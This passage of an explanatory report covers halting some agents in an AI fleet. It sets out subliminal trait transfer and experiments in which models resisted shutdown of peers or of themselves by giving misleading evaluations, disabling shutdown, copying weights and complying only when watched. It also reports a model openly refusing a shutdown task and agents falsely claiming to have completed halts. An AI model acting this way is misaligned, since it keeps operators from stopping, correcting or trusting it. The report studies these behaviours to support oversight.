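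Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes. Their theory explains why a common starting point matters. In simplified form, let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let g list how strongly the model's output on one number prompt responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, the sum of each response multiplied by the corresponding change. Training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by about

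η(g·d)g,

where η is a small positive learning rate. To find out whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by d in the same way:

η(g·d)(g·d) = η(g·d)².

A square can't be negative, so a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer, even though the prompt is only about numbers. If the two models start with different weights, their outputs also differ for unrelated reasons, and this guarantee no longer holds.

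Later work suggests that a shared base greatly strengthens the effect but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, on number sequences. They counted how often a student named the teacher's favorite animal with a higher probability than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
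|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A fleet of copies most resembles the cases with the largest effects, where the models share a base model. Using a different base model for the retrained copies would probably reduce the risk that they pick up traits from the others, but might not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that traits can also pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects, and the records of working agents cover far more than number sequences.

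Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that pushes its answers toward the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights.

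Removing every mention of the trait from the data may not help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can survive faithful paraphrasing of the text.

Traits can also spread through visible examples in training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose training reward tended to favor answers with goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions, and the habit spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, whose training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't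 separate the effect of training on reused answers from the effect of the reward, so the case doesn't show how much the data alone contributed.

Changing the whole fleet at once would stop the old copies from producing more data, but it wouldn't remove what they had already written. An operator can record which version produced each piece of text and exclude everything from versions with the trait from training data. This is safer than searching for the trait itself, because a search might find every mention of goblins and still miss a preference hidden in a list of numbers.

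## Agents that act to keep other agents running

The agents that keep running can also actively oppose a partial halt. In peer-preservation, an agent learns that another agent is about to be stopped and acts against its instructions in order to keep that agent running. An agent can have a reason to do this because of an ordinary goal, but in experiments, language models protected other models even when their assigned task gave them no such reason.

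### How a goal can make a peer worth protecting

Suppose the value of an agent's goal depends on which agents are running. Let S be the set of agents running now, and V(S) the value the agent can expect with all of them at work. If the operator stops peer j, this changes to V(S without j). Interfering with the halt costs the agent c, which includes the effort and whatever follows if someone notices. The agent has a reason to protect j if

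V(S) − V(S without j) > c.

If the goal is worth 10 with the peer running and 6 without it, and interfering subtracts 1, the agent ends up with 9 if it prevents the halt and 6 if it allows it. The agent needs no attachment to the peer to have this incentive, and would have the same reason to protect a test server.

Interference may also fail. If success gains the agent 4 units of value and each attempt loses it 1, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 25%. An operator can therefore weaken the incentive by preventing agents from accessing the controls, even if they value the peer just as much.

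Spare copies of an agent can defeat a halt, but they also give the other agents less reason to resist it. If another instance can take over a halted peer's work at once, the goal may still be worth 9.5 instead of 10, and preventing that loss of 0.5 doesn't justify giving up 1 to resist. But the spare copies can run out. If two peers do the same job, and the goal is worth 10 with both, 9.5 with one and 2 with neither, the first halt lowers its value by 0.5 and the second by 7.5. An agent that ignored the first halt might therefore resist the second.

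The difference a peer makes to an agent's goal can also be negative. If the peer uses up the shared token quota, the goal might be worth 10 with the peer running and 11 with it halted. The agent then has a reason to get the peer halted, for instance by giving it an unfairly bad review.

### Why indifference to its own shutdown doesn't cover a peer's

Most theory on this incentive concerns an agent's own shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

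One proposed solution is to make the agent indifferent. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that cared whether it was destroyed would try to take control of the explosives or the person, whereas an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

A later article, also called *Utility indifference*, gives a formula for this. Let U_X be the agent's normal goal and U_Y its goal once someone has pressed the button, such as shutting down cleanly. After the press, the agent's score is U_Y plus an offset θ, where

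θ = (best expected U_X) − (best expected U_Y).

If the best plan for the normal goal is worth 10 and a clean shutdown is worth 1, the offset θ added to the value of shutdown is 9, so the agent expects 10 either way. According to the article, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein exposed a flaw in this version. The offset subtracts the value of one of the agent's own goals, which could give the agent a reason to make that goal harder to achieve.

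Even a flawless offset would leave the incentive to protect a peer untouched. In the earlier example, an agent with an offset for its own button can expect the following:

| | Peer running | Peer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Own button not pressed | 10 | 6 |
| Own button pressed | 10 | 6 |

The offset makes the two rows equal, but the columns still differ by 4. This agent would leave its own button alone but accept a loss of 1 to stop someone from pressing its peer's. It could do this and still meet all of Thornley's conditions, because they apply only to the agent's own button. *Corrigibility* also calls for an agent to pass its shutdown behavior on to any new subsystems it creates. That would cover a subagent the agent had launched, but not a teammate the operator had started.

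The obvious fix is a second offset, worth 4 whenever the operator stops the peer. In *Indifference*, Armstrong (2019) develops this idea with Henrik Åslund for changes of goal rather than halts. In their design, each of several agents is indifferent to changes in its own reward function and in those of all the others.

The number of offsets can grow quickly with the size of the fleet. An agent with nine peers faces 2⁹ = 512 combinations of running and stopped peers, and if the value of its goal depends on the combination, each one needs its own offset. Full compensation also removes the agent's reason to prepare for a halt. The agent might raise the value of its goal after the halt from 6 to 8 by asking the peer for its notes in advance, but the offset would then shrink from 4 to 2, and the agent would still expect a total of 10.

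A language model has no explicit utility function that an engineer could add an offset to. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a model protects its peers.

### Tests in which honest work would shut down a peer

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues tested five models from US companies (OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and three open-weight models from Chinese companies (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). Each model played a "critic" agent at an invented company. In some of the six scenarios, it evaluated a peer agent's work, which was too poor to pass. In others, it managed files on a server that held the peer's weights. If the critic did its task honestly, the company would shut down the peer or delete the peer's weights.

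The critic had no instruction to protect the peer. It learned about their shared history from a company file, from that file and its own instructions together, or from a summary in its memory. The history was good (a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), neutral (5.2) or bad (2.1). The correct way to do the task was the same for all three histories, so any difference in the critic's behavior between them came from the relationship.

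The researchers measured four kinds of misconduct: giving a misleading evaluation, disabling the shutdown process, complying only when the critic expected monitoring, and copying the peer's weights to another server. All eight models protected peers in at least some of these ways. They protected even peers they recognized as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more often, with rates of up to 99%.

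That maximum is weak evidence of how a typical model behaves. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) and *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) give rates from an earlier version of the study, which covered seven of the models. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Dietrich reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled shutdown in up to 95% of trials and copied a trusted peer's weights in up to 97%. GPT 5.2 gave misleading evaluations and tampered with the shutdown at moderate rates, regardless of its history with the peer, but never copied weights.

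Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeals process. Dietrich notes that an open refusal lets the operator hear the objection and decide what to do next, but that a model that overrides instructions on its own ethical judgment is also harder to correct. In a partial halt, open refusal is easier to handle than covert intervention because the operator knows that the peer is still running and can stop it another way. After a covert intervention, the dashboard may show an agent as stopped when it is still running somewhere else.

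The researchers also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that companies use to run agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights in these programs too. This makes it less likely that the behavior depends on unusual test software, though the company and the planned shutdown were still invented.

### Stronger self-preservation when a peer is present

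The presence of a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 faced shutdown decisions with and without a peer in the scenario. The largest reported increases in resistance to the model's own shutdown were:

| Model | Experiment | Without a peer | With a peer |
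|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Potter and colleagues, as reported by Dietrich | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Potter and colleagues, as reported by Kahn | 1% | 31% on average |
| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |

Gemini 3 Flash's written reasoning suggests one way this could happen. The model treated its own survival as something the peer needed, and wrote that a shutdown would make the peer "lose its partner". But the scenarios with a peer also gave the model more to read, including an account of a past relationship, and that story may explain some of the increase. A control with an equally long history involving an ordinary software tool would help separate the effect of the story from the effect of the peer's existence.

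Yang sorted the four models into three profiles, according to whether they overrode the decision strategically, refused on principle, or complied fully.

Tests of a single agent could therefore underestimate resistance in a fleet, where every agent has peers. An operator who relied on the 2% resistance rate measured when Gemini 3 Flash ran alone would be badly prepared if its rate among teammates were 83%.

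### What a replication confirmed

Later in 2026, a separate group repeated the tests on five of Potter and colleagues' eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. They tested only the kinds of misconduct for which the original study had found a statistically significant effect. In most scenarios, the critics again protected a peer more when their history with it was better.

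The size of the effect was less stable. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Chance explains some of this, since a rate of 50% measured in 50 runs has a margin of error of about 14 points. But Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own setup unchanged. Google may have changed the model without changing its name, so a published rate may not describe the version an operator is using today.

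The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Kahn had reported in April that Potter's team had not yet studied this case. Across the four models tested, protection of the employee didn't differ significantly from protection of an AI agent.

Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less, though the decline was uneven. The smallest model often didn't open the memory that described the relationship, so the researchers added a reminder, which raised the share of runs where it opened the memory from about 46% to 99%. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often and made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Kimi K3 showed no consistent pattern. An operator therefore can't count on a larger model or more reasoning to remove the behavior.

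The researchers compared three successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points), but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while complying only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A safety test for weight copying alone would have shown a large improvement.

### Which explanations fit

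Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models behaved this way. Kahn lists the study's possible explanations: role-playing, patterns picked up from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models.

Goal pursuit, as described by the incentive formula, does not explain the models' behavior in these tests well. The assigned task, grading a peer honestly, is no easier if the peer survives, so V(S) and V(S without j) are about equal and a model only loses by interfering. A wider goal, such as the company's success, could explain why a model protects a trusted peer that contributes to it, but models also protected uncooperative peers, which would contribute little.

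Simple confusion also seems unlikely to explain the misbehavior, at least for one model. In 99% of the replication's transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning both mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. Another language model classified the transcripts, so the exact figure is less certain than the general pattern.

Prompt wording is a more serious concern. Kahn describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on earlier tests in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. The researchers attributed the scheming largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Scheming dropped to almost nothing without such language, and they noted that companies' real prompts almost never contain it. Song answered that her team's prompts didn't stress the goal either.

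If so, the DeepMind result doesn't explain peer-preservation away. It also concerned models protecting themselves rather than other models, so the two findings are compatible. But it shows that a few sentences can create or remove this kind of behavior. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) similarly found, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, that resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A trust score of 9.5 out of 10 could act like a sentence that stresses a goal, by suggesting to the model that the relationship is what matters in the scenario.

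*SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on the other explanations. Its benchmark has 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the runs where agents did this, the person didn't get the outcome they needed. Most of the scenarios concern the agent's own fate, but some compare it with the fate of others.

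In one comparison, the agent labeled transcripts that would be used to train a lie detector. It labeled deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of runs when the detector was going to monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when the detector was going to monitor a peer agent or a human employee. In another comparison, the agent had to say which services to keep in a cost cut. It wrongly protected an ordinary tool in 64% of runs and itself in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

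These results, and the replication's finding that models protected a human employee about as much as an agent, count against the idea that models have a special loyalty to other AIs. A general reluctance to cause harm or loss fits better, and it would also explain Claude Haiku 4.5's open refusals. Zhang and colleagues found strong signs of such reluctance when people were affected. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes. But reluctance to cause harm doesn't explain why some models hid what they were doing, or why a good working relationship made so much difference.

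Role-playing is hard to rule out. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, two of the models in *SURVAIVAL*, noted in their reasoning in 95% and 98% of runs that they were probably in a test, but they still resisted in 29% and 48%. A model that knows it is in a test may be acting out the part that the story suggests. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen3.8-27B may have been doing this, because it kept referring to its assigned goal and planned to hide its actions. They point out that an agent that only plays a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm once it has tools. An operator's fleet might contain cues like those in the story, such as notes in which two agents thank each other for months of good work.

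### Halts from outside the fleet

In Potter and colleagues' tests, either the critic's evaluation triggers the peer's shutdown or the critic's handling of the files decides whether the peer's weights survive. Some fleets also give agents a part in stopping others. In Claude Code's agent teams, the lead instance can send another a shutdown request, and in MeshHeal the agents review one another and isolate those that perform badly. More often, an operator stops an agent from outside without involving the others. Another agent can't protect the peer then by biasing an evaluation, and would have to interfere with the halt or undo it afterwards.

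Zhang and colleagues measured how much it matters whether an agent has to carry out its own halt or restriction. They compared scenarios where it did with scenarios where the halt or restriction was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent blocked it.

| | Agent must carry out the step | Step happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent resisted | 30% | 35% |
| Runs in which resistance blocked the outcome | 24% | about 16% |

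When the agent had to carry out the halt itself, it usually agreed and then put the step off, went back to other work or let the conversation end. These tactics can't prevent a halt that is already scheduled, and in that case agents mostly objected openly, though some canceled the scheduled job. A halt from outside is therefore more likely to succeed, but agents that do prevent it do so by deliberately interfering.

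Agents may interfere more often when the agent being halted is not themselves. *SURVAIVAL* includes cases in which an agent has to shut down its own subagent, another instance of the same model, or another related agent. Of the cases in which agents resisted, 70% involved direct intervention, compared with 19% across all types of decision. These cases are the closest match in the experiments to a fleet of copies, but the agent still had to carry out the halt itself.

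None of these experiments tests the case that matters most to a fleet operator, in which the halt comes from outside and targets a peer. The agents in the July 2026 incident cooperated extensively, but the evidence shows them helping one another with work, not defending one another against an operator. The rate of such interference in ordinary fleets is therefore unknown. It could be much lower than in the experiments, because an agent would first have to learn about the halt and then have a way to prevent or reverse it.

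An agent may also restart a stopped peer only because it thinks the peer crashed. The operator could prevent this mistake by labeling the peer as deliberately stopped and clearly instructing other agents not to restart it. Any later restart would then be much stronger evidence of peer-preservation.

### Making protection less likely

Dietrich proposes hiding the models' identities from one another. He works on TRUST, a system in which several models rate political statements and a supervisor model combines their ratings. The supervisor would see the label "Critical Advocate" but not the name of the model behind it, and the system would keep the full record for audits. Dietrich hasn't tested whether this reduces protection, and it may not change much if models protect a human employee as readily as an AI, as the replication suggests. Withholding the history of cooperation from an agent that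 evaluates its peers seems more promising, because that history had a clear effect in both studies. This may be difficult in a fleet whose agents read the same notes every day.

A milder halt may also provoke less resistance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's configuration and data, the share of runs in which resistance blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. It fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scenarios concerned the agent's own fate, but the incentive formula implies a similar effect for peers. If an operator pauses the peer for an hour instead of deleting it, the goal might be worth 9.5 instead of 6, and an agent that loses 1 by interfering would no longer gain overall.

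A reliable fallback may help more when an agent resists because it expects the work to go unfinished. In the same experiments, agents resisted and gave the task as their reason in 12% of all runs, but in about 6% when the scenario ensured that the work would get done without them. The share of runs in which they resisted and cited their own fate didn't change.

An operator who asks one agent to stop another should not rely on the first agent's report that it has done so. In *SURVAIVAL*, agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of the cases of resistance. In 35%, they promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9%, they claimed to have completed a step they hadn't taken. If the lead agent reports that instance 7 has stopped, the operator still has to check whether instance 7's process is running.

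## Measuring the effect on the agents left running

Comparing the halted agents with the ones that kept running can give a misleading picture of what a partial halt did, because the halt may have changed both groups. Suppose an operator rolls back two of ten coding agents. A week later, the two restored agents make errors on 5% of their tasks and the other eight on 6%, so the rollback seems to have helped. But if all ten would have made errors on 4% of their tasks without the rollback, it raised the error rate in both groups. The eight may have been misreading the restored agents' notes, for example.

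Comparing the eight with their own record from the week before has a different problem, since that week's tasks may have been easier.

### The assumption that a halt breaks

In an ordinary randomized experiment, researchers treat some randomly chosen units and compare their average outcome with that of the rest. This works if there is no interference, meaning that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. For ten agents, let aᵢ be 1 if the operator halts agent i and 0 if not. Agent i's outcome Yᵢ could depend on what happens to all ten, but the assumption reduces this to

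Yᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, a₁₀) = Yᵢ(aᵢ).

If halting one agent doesn't affect the others, each agent has two possible outcomes, one if the operator halts it and one if not. Without that assumption, each agent in a fleet of ten has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, one for each combination of halted and running agents.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measures how much interference can distort the result of an experiment, using one in which Airbnb charged some hosts a higher platform fee. If the fee makes one apartment less attractive, some guests book a nearby one without the fee instead. A simple comparison counts each of these bookings twice, as a loss for the listing with the fee and as part of the baseline for the listing without it.

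The researchers ran two experiments side by side. In a quarter of the clusters of similar listings, they randomized the fee for each listing separately. In the rest, all the listings in a cluster got the same fee, so guests who switched to a similar apartment usually found the same fee there. When listings were randomized separately, the estimated loss from the fee was 0.345 bookings per listing. At least 19.76% of that estimate, or about 0.07 bookings, was interference bias.

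Halts can produce a much larger error. If ten agents have ten tasks each and the operator stops two before they begin, the other eight may finish all 100 tasks, an average of 12.5 each, while the halted agents finish none. A simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that each halt reduced output by 12.5 tasks, although the fleet lost no output.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Hudgens and Halloran (2008) defined separate effects for groups whose members affect one another. Their definitions are common in vaccine research, where one person's vaccination can protect another, and Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, set them out for that case. For a partial halt, let α be the share of a group's agents that the operator halts. Let Ȳ(1; α) be the average outcome of the halted agents in such a group and Ȳ(0; α)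 that of the running ones. Compared with a group in which the operator halts nobody, the effects are:

- Direct effect: Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α)
- Spillover effect: Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; 0)
- Total effect: Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; 0)

A positive number here means more errors, but Jia and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their positive numbers mean fewer infections. Either way, the total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects, because Ȳ(0; α) cancels out.

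In the rollback example, α is 0.2. The direct effect is 5 − 6 = −1 percentage point, which is the apparent improvement. The spillover effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points, and the total effect is 5 − 4 = 1 point. Hudgens and Halloran also define an overall effect, the change in the average for the whole group. It equals

α × total effect + (1 − α) × spillover effect,

which here is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 points. Most of the damage is therefore in agents that the operator never touched.

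Unlike a vaccinated person, who can still fall ill, a terminated agent does no tasks and so has no error rate. The direct and total effects of a termination therefore make sense only for outcomes such as the number of completed tasks. The spillover effect is not limited in this way because it involves only running agents.

### Randomizing groups, then agents

To measure the spillover effect, researchers compare running agents in groups with halts to running agents in groups without any, so they need more than one group. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) describes a two-stage design that provides both kinds of group. Researchers first randomly assign each group a treatment plan, such as the share of members to treat, and then randomly choose which members of each group to treat.

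Suppose an operator has 20 isolated groups of ten agents. The operator picks ten groups at random and halts two randomly chosen agents in each.

| Agents | Number | Tasks with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 20 | no tasks |
| Running, in groups with halts | 80 | 6% |
| Running, in groups without halts | 100 | 4% |

The spillover effect is 2 percentage points. Comparing running agents within a single group would not reveal it, because all eight running agents in a group with halts are exposed to those halts. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) uses a very similar layout in a simulation, with 300 units in 20 clusters, half of which contain one treated unit each. It calls the three kinds of unit "treated", "spillover" and "pure control".

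Isolation is hard to achieve. The groups need separate repositories, queues, notes and token quotas, and their own reviewers if people approve their actions. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were also meant to be isolated from one another, but the isolation failed when some of them found the package service. If halts in one group also slow down agents in the control groups, the estimated effect will be too low.

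With more groups, the operator can try halting several shares of the agents, such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and find out whether the harm grows steadily or jumps at some point. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) provides tests for such experiments. Applied here, one tests the hypothesis that halting some agents has no effect on any agent left running, and another tests the hypothesis that the effect on each running agent stays below a limit chosen in advance. The second may be more useful to an operator who can tolerate a small effect.

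These designs often assume that the effect depends only on how many members are treated, not on which ones. That is reasonable for ten interchangeable coding agents but not for a team with an orchestrator. An operator should count halting an orchestrator and halting a worker as different interventions.

Real operators also don't choose agents at random. They tend to stop the worst ones, which improves the average of those that remain even if none of them changes. If two agents make errors on 12% of tasks and the other eight on 4%, the group's average is 5.6%, and halting the two lowers it to 4% even with no spillover. To avoid this bias, the operator can use the same rule to pick two candidates in each of the 20 groups, but halt them in only ten. The operator can then compare the other eight agents in those ten groups with the other eight in the groups where the candidates kept running.

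### Counting groups instead of agents

The 180 running agents in the example don't provide 180 independent pieces of evidence, because agents in the same group read the same notes. One misleading note can raise the error rate of all eight.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), Zheng, Luo and Luu tested whether copies of one model stay independent once they interact. Groups of eight copies discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire. In one scenario, the copies' scores on five traits shifted by a combined 1.68 points on average, compared with 0.76 for copies that had the same private instructions but no discussion. A second scenario with a different budget gave nearly the same difference. Treating the eight agents as independent would have overstated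 the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. They conclude that each interacting group should count as one observation.

For the halt experiment, this means comparing ten group averages with ten others. A permutation test does this without assuming anything about how errors are distributed. If the halts had no effect, it wouldn't matter which ten groups had them, so the operator can calculate the difference for all 184,756 ways of choosing ten groups from 20 and check how often it is at least as large as the real one. With only three groups on each side, there are just 20 ways to choose, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

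Differences between groups also limit what the operator can detect. Suppose there are 10 groups in each condition, and their error rates have a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to the halt. The standard error of the difference is then 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9 points, so an effect of 2 points is only about 2.2 standard errors. Detecting an effect of 1 point equally well would take about 80 groups in total. Giving each agent more tasks wouldn't help much if the variation comes from the groups themselves.

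### Switching one fleet back and forth

An operator with a single fleet can use a switchback experiment, which repeatedly turns an intervention on and off for a whole system. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers use it, their behavior may affect the other drivers, so the company switches the whole city between the old and new algorithms.

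To measure the effect of a partial halt, the operator could divide two weeks into 56 six-hour blocks and flip a coin before each one. If it comes up heads, two of the ten agents pause for that block. The spillover effect is the difference in the other eight agents' error rates between the two kinds of block. Even if those eight complete thousands of tasks, the experiment contains only 56 random assignments, and *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone is little guide to an experiment's statistical power.

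The main weakness is carryover, an effect of one block that continues into the next. A queue that built up during a halt may take an hour to clear, which makes the following normal block look worse than it should. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover ends after a fixed number of periods. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, instead let it fade gradually, in proportion to

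exp(−time since the switch / mixing time).

"Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing" shows that when effects carry over from one block to the next, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than 1/T^(1/3), where T is the length of the experiment. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times if there were no carryover. Discarding the data from a burn-in period after every switch almost restores the faster rate. With a mixing time of one hour, about 5% of the carryover is left after three hours, so the operator could discard the first half of each six-hour block.

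A burn-in period doesn't remove effects that persist in agents' memory. Suppose that during the first halt an agent writes "finish quickly, agents are being stopped" in the notes file, and that this advice causes 1.5 points of the 2-percentage-point rise in the error rate. From then on, agents make errors on 5.5% of tasks in normal blocks and 6% in halted ones. The estimated spillover effect is then 0.5 points, although the halts raised the error rate by up to 2 points. Hu and Wager's assumption explicitly excludes effects that accumulate or persist. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations with language models, where earlier prompts and answers influence later behavior.

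Restoring the notes file to a saved version before each block removes this contamination, but the experiment then measures only what a halt does within six hours. To measure a lasting effect, the operator needs separate groups that each stay in one condition throughout. Holtz and colleagues similarly consider switchbacks difficult for Airbnb, because guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book.

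Agents might also anticipate a halt, as one agent tried to do with the resets in July 2026. If the operator alternates halted and normal blocks on a fixed schedule, agents that keep notes could discover the pattern and change their behavior in advance. Choosing at random whether each block is halted or normal makes this harder.

### Separating the routes

To learn which route produced a 2-point spillover effect, the operator can block one route and measure how much of the effect remains. This is similar to estimating a controlled direct effect, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* illustrates with birth control pills. A pill might directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which carries its own risk. The controlled direct effect is the pill's effect on thrombosis risk with pregnancy status held fixed. Hudgens and Halloran define "direct" differently, as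 *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out.

| What the operator does | Route it isolates | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Holds load constant by withdrawing the stopped agents' tasks | load | also prevents the others from taking over those tasks |
| Hides or resets the stopped agents' notes, messages and queue entries | shared state | may also hide the fact that an agent has stopped |
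| Freezes the weights | training data | matters only if the agents are still learning |
| Replaces the stopped agent with an equivalent one | changed teammates | also restores capacity, so load must be the same in both conditions |

If the spillover effect falls from 2 points to 0.5 when load stays constant, changes in load caused most of it, probably through queue delays or exhausted quotas. The groups without halts need the same treatment as the groups with halts. If the operator resets the notes only in groups with halts, the comparison mixes the effect of the halt with the effect of losing useful notes.

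Freezing the weights can also keep the groups in an experiment from affecting each other through training. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes "symbiosis bias", which arises when two recommendation algorithms in a test learn from each other's data. If all 20 groups of agents contribute to one training run, halts in ten of them change the weights in all 20. The control groups then receive the same learned change, so comparing the groups can't reveal it. The alternative is to train separate weights for each group.

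An equivalent replacement has the same model version, role, instructions and tools as the stopped agent. If it also receives the stopped agent's memory, any remaining effect probably comes from how the other agents react to the halt. If it doesn't, the effect also includes the loss of the information in that memory.

Removing an agent and replacing it can give very different estimates of each agent's importance. In PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, Lu and colleagues found that importance was spread much more evenly across agents when an agent's underlying model was replaced but its role was kept (an evenness score of 0.93 out of 1) than when the agent was removed (0.58). An operator who tested only replacements could therefore overlook how much a team depends on having an agent in the orchestrator's role.

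The two remaining routes need other comparisons. For mixed versions, the operator can replace the halted agent once with the current version and once with an older one. For deliberate protection, the operator can make the same agent unavailable in every group, but tell the other agents in half of the groups that the halt was planned and those in the other half that the hardware failed. If the agents told of a planned halt try to restart the missing agent more often, this would suggest that they are resisting the halt itself.

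The effects of separate routes don't have to add up. In the following invented results, holding load constant removes 1.5 points and resetting the notes removes 1 point, although the whole effect is only 2:

| | Notes left in place | Notes reset |
|---|---|---|
| Load rises after the halt | 6% errors | 5% errors |
| Load held constant | 4.5% errors | 4% errors |

The overlap could arise because busy agents don't have time to check an outdated note. An operator who tests one route at a time would double-count the half point that depends on both routes, so the combinations are worth testing.

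Zheng and colleagues' experiment included a third condition, in which agents worked alone but produced about as much text as the discussion groups. Their questionnaire scores shifted by 1.45 points, compared with 1.68 in the discussion groups and 0.76 in the other condition. The 0.23-point difference between the solo agents and the discussion groups could be due to chance. Without the solo condition, the discussion groups' whole shift might have looked like the result of talking to others.

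### What to record

An error rate alone won't reveal whether the agents took over forbidden work or tried to undo the halt. The operator should also record:

- Task takeover: who had each task before the halt, who finished it, and whether the operator had canceled it.
- Messages about the missing agent: when the others first noticed its absence, what reason they gave for it, and whether they discussed restarting it.
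- Retries: repeated calls, timeouts and quota errors, which help to distinguish overload from a change in what the agents are trying to do.
- Behavior after the halted agents return: how long any change lasts once the team is complete and the queues are back to normal.

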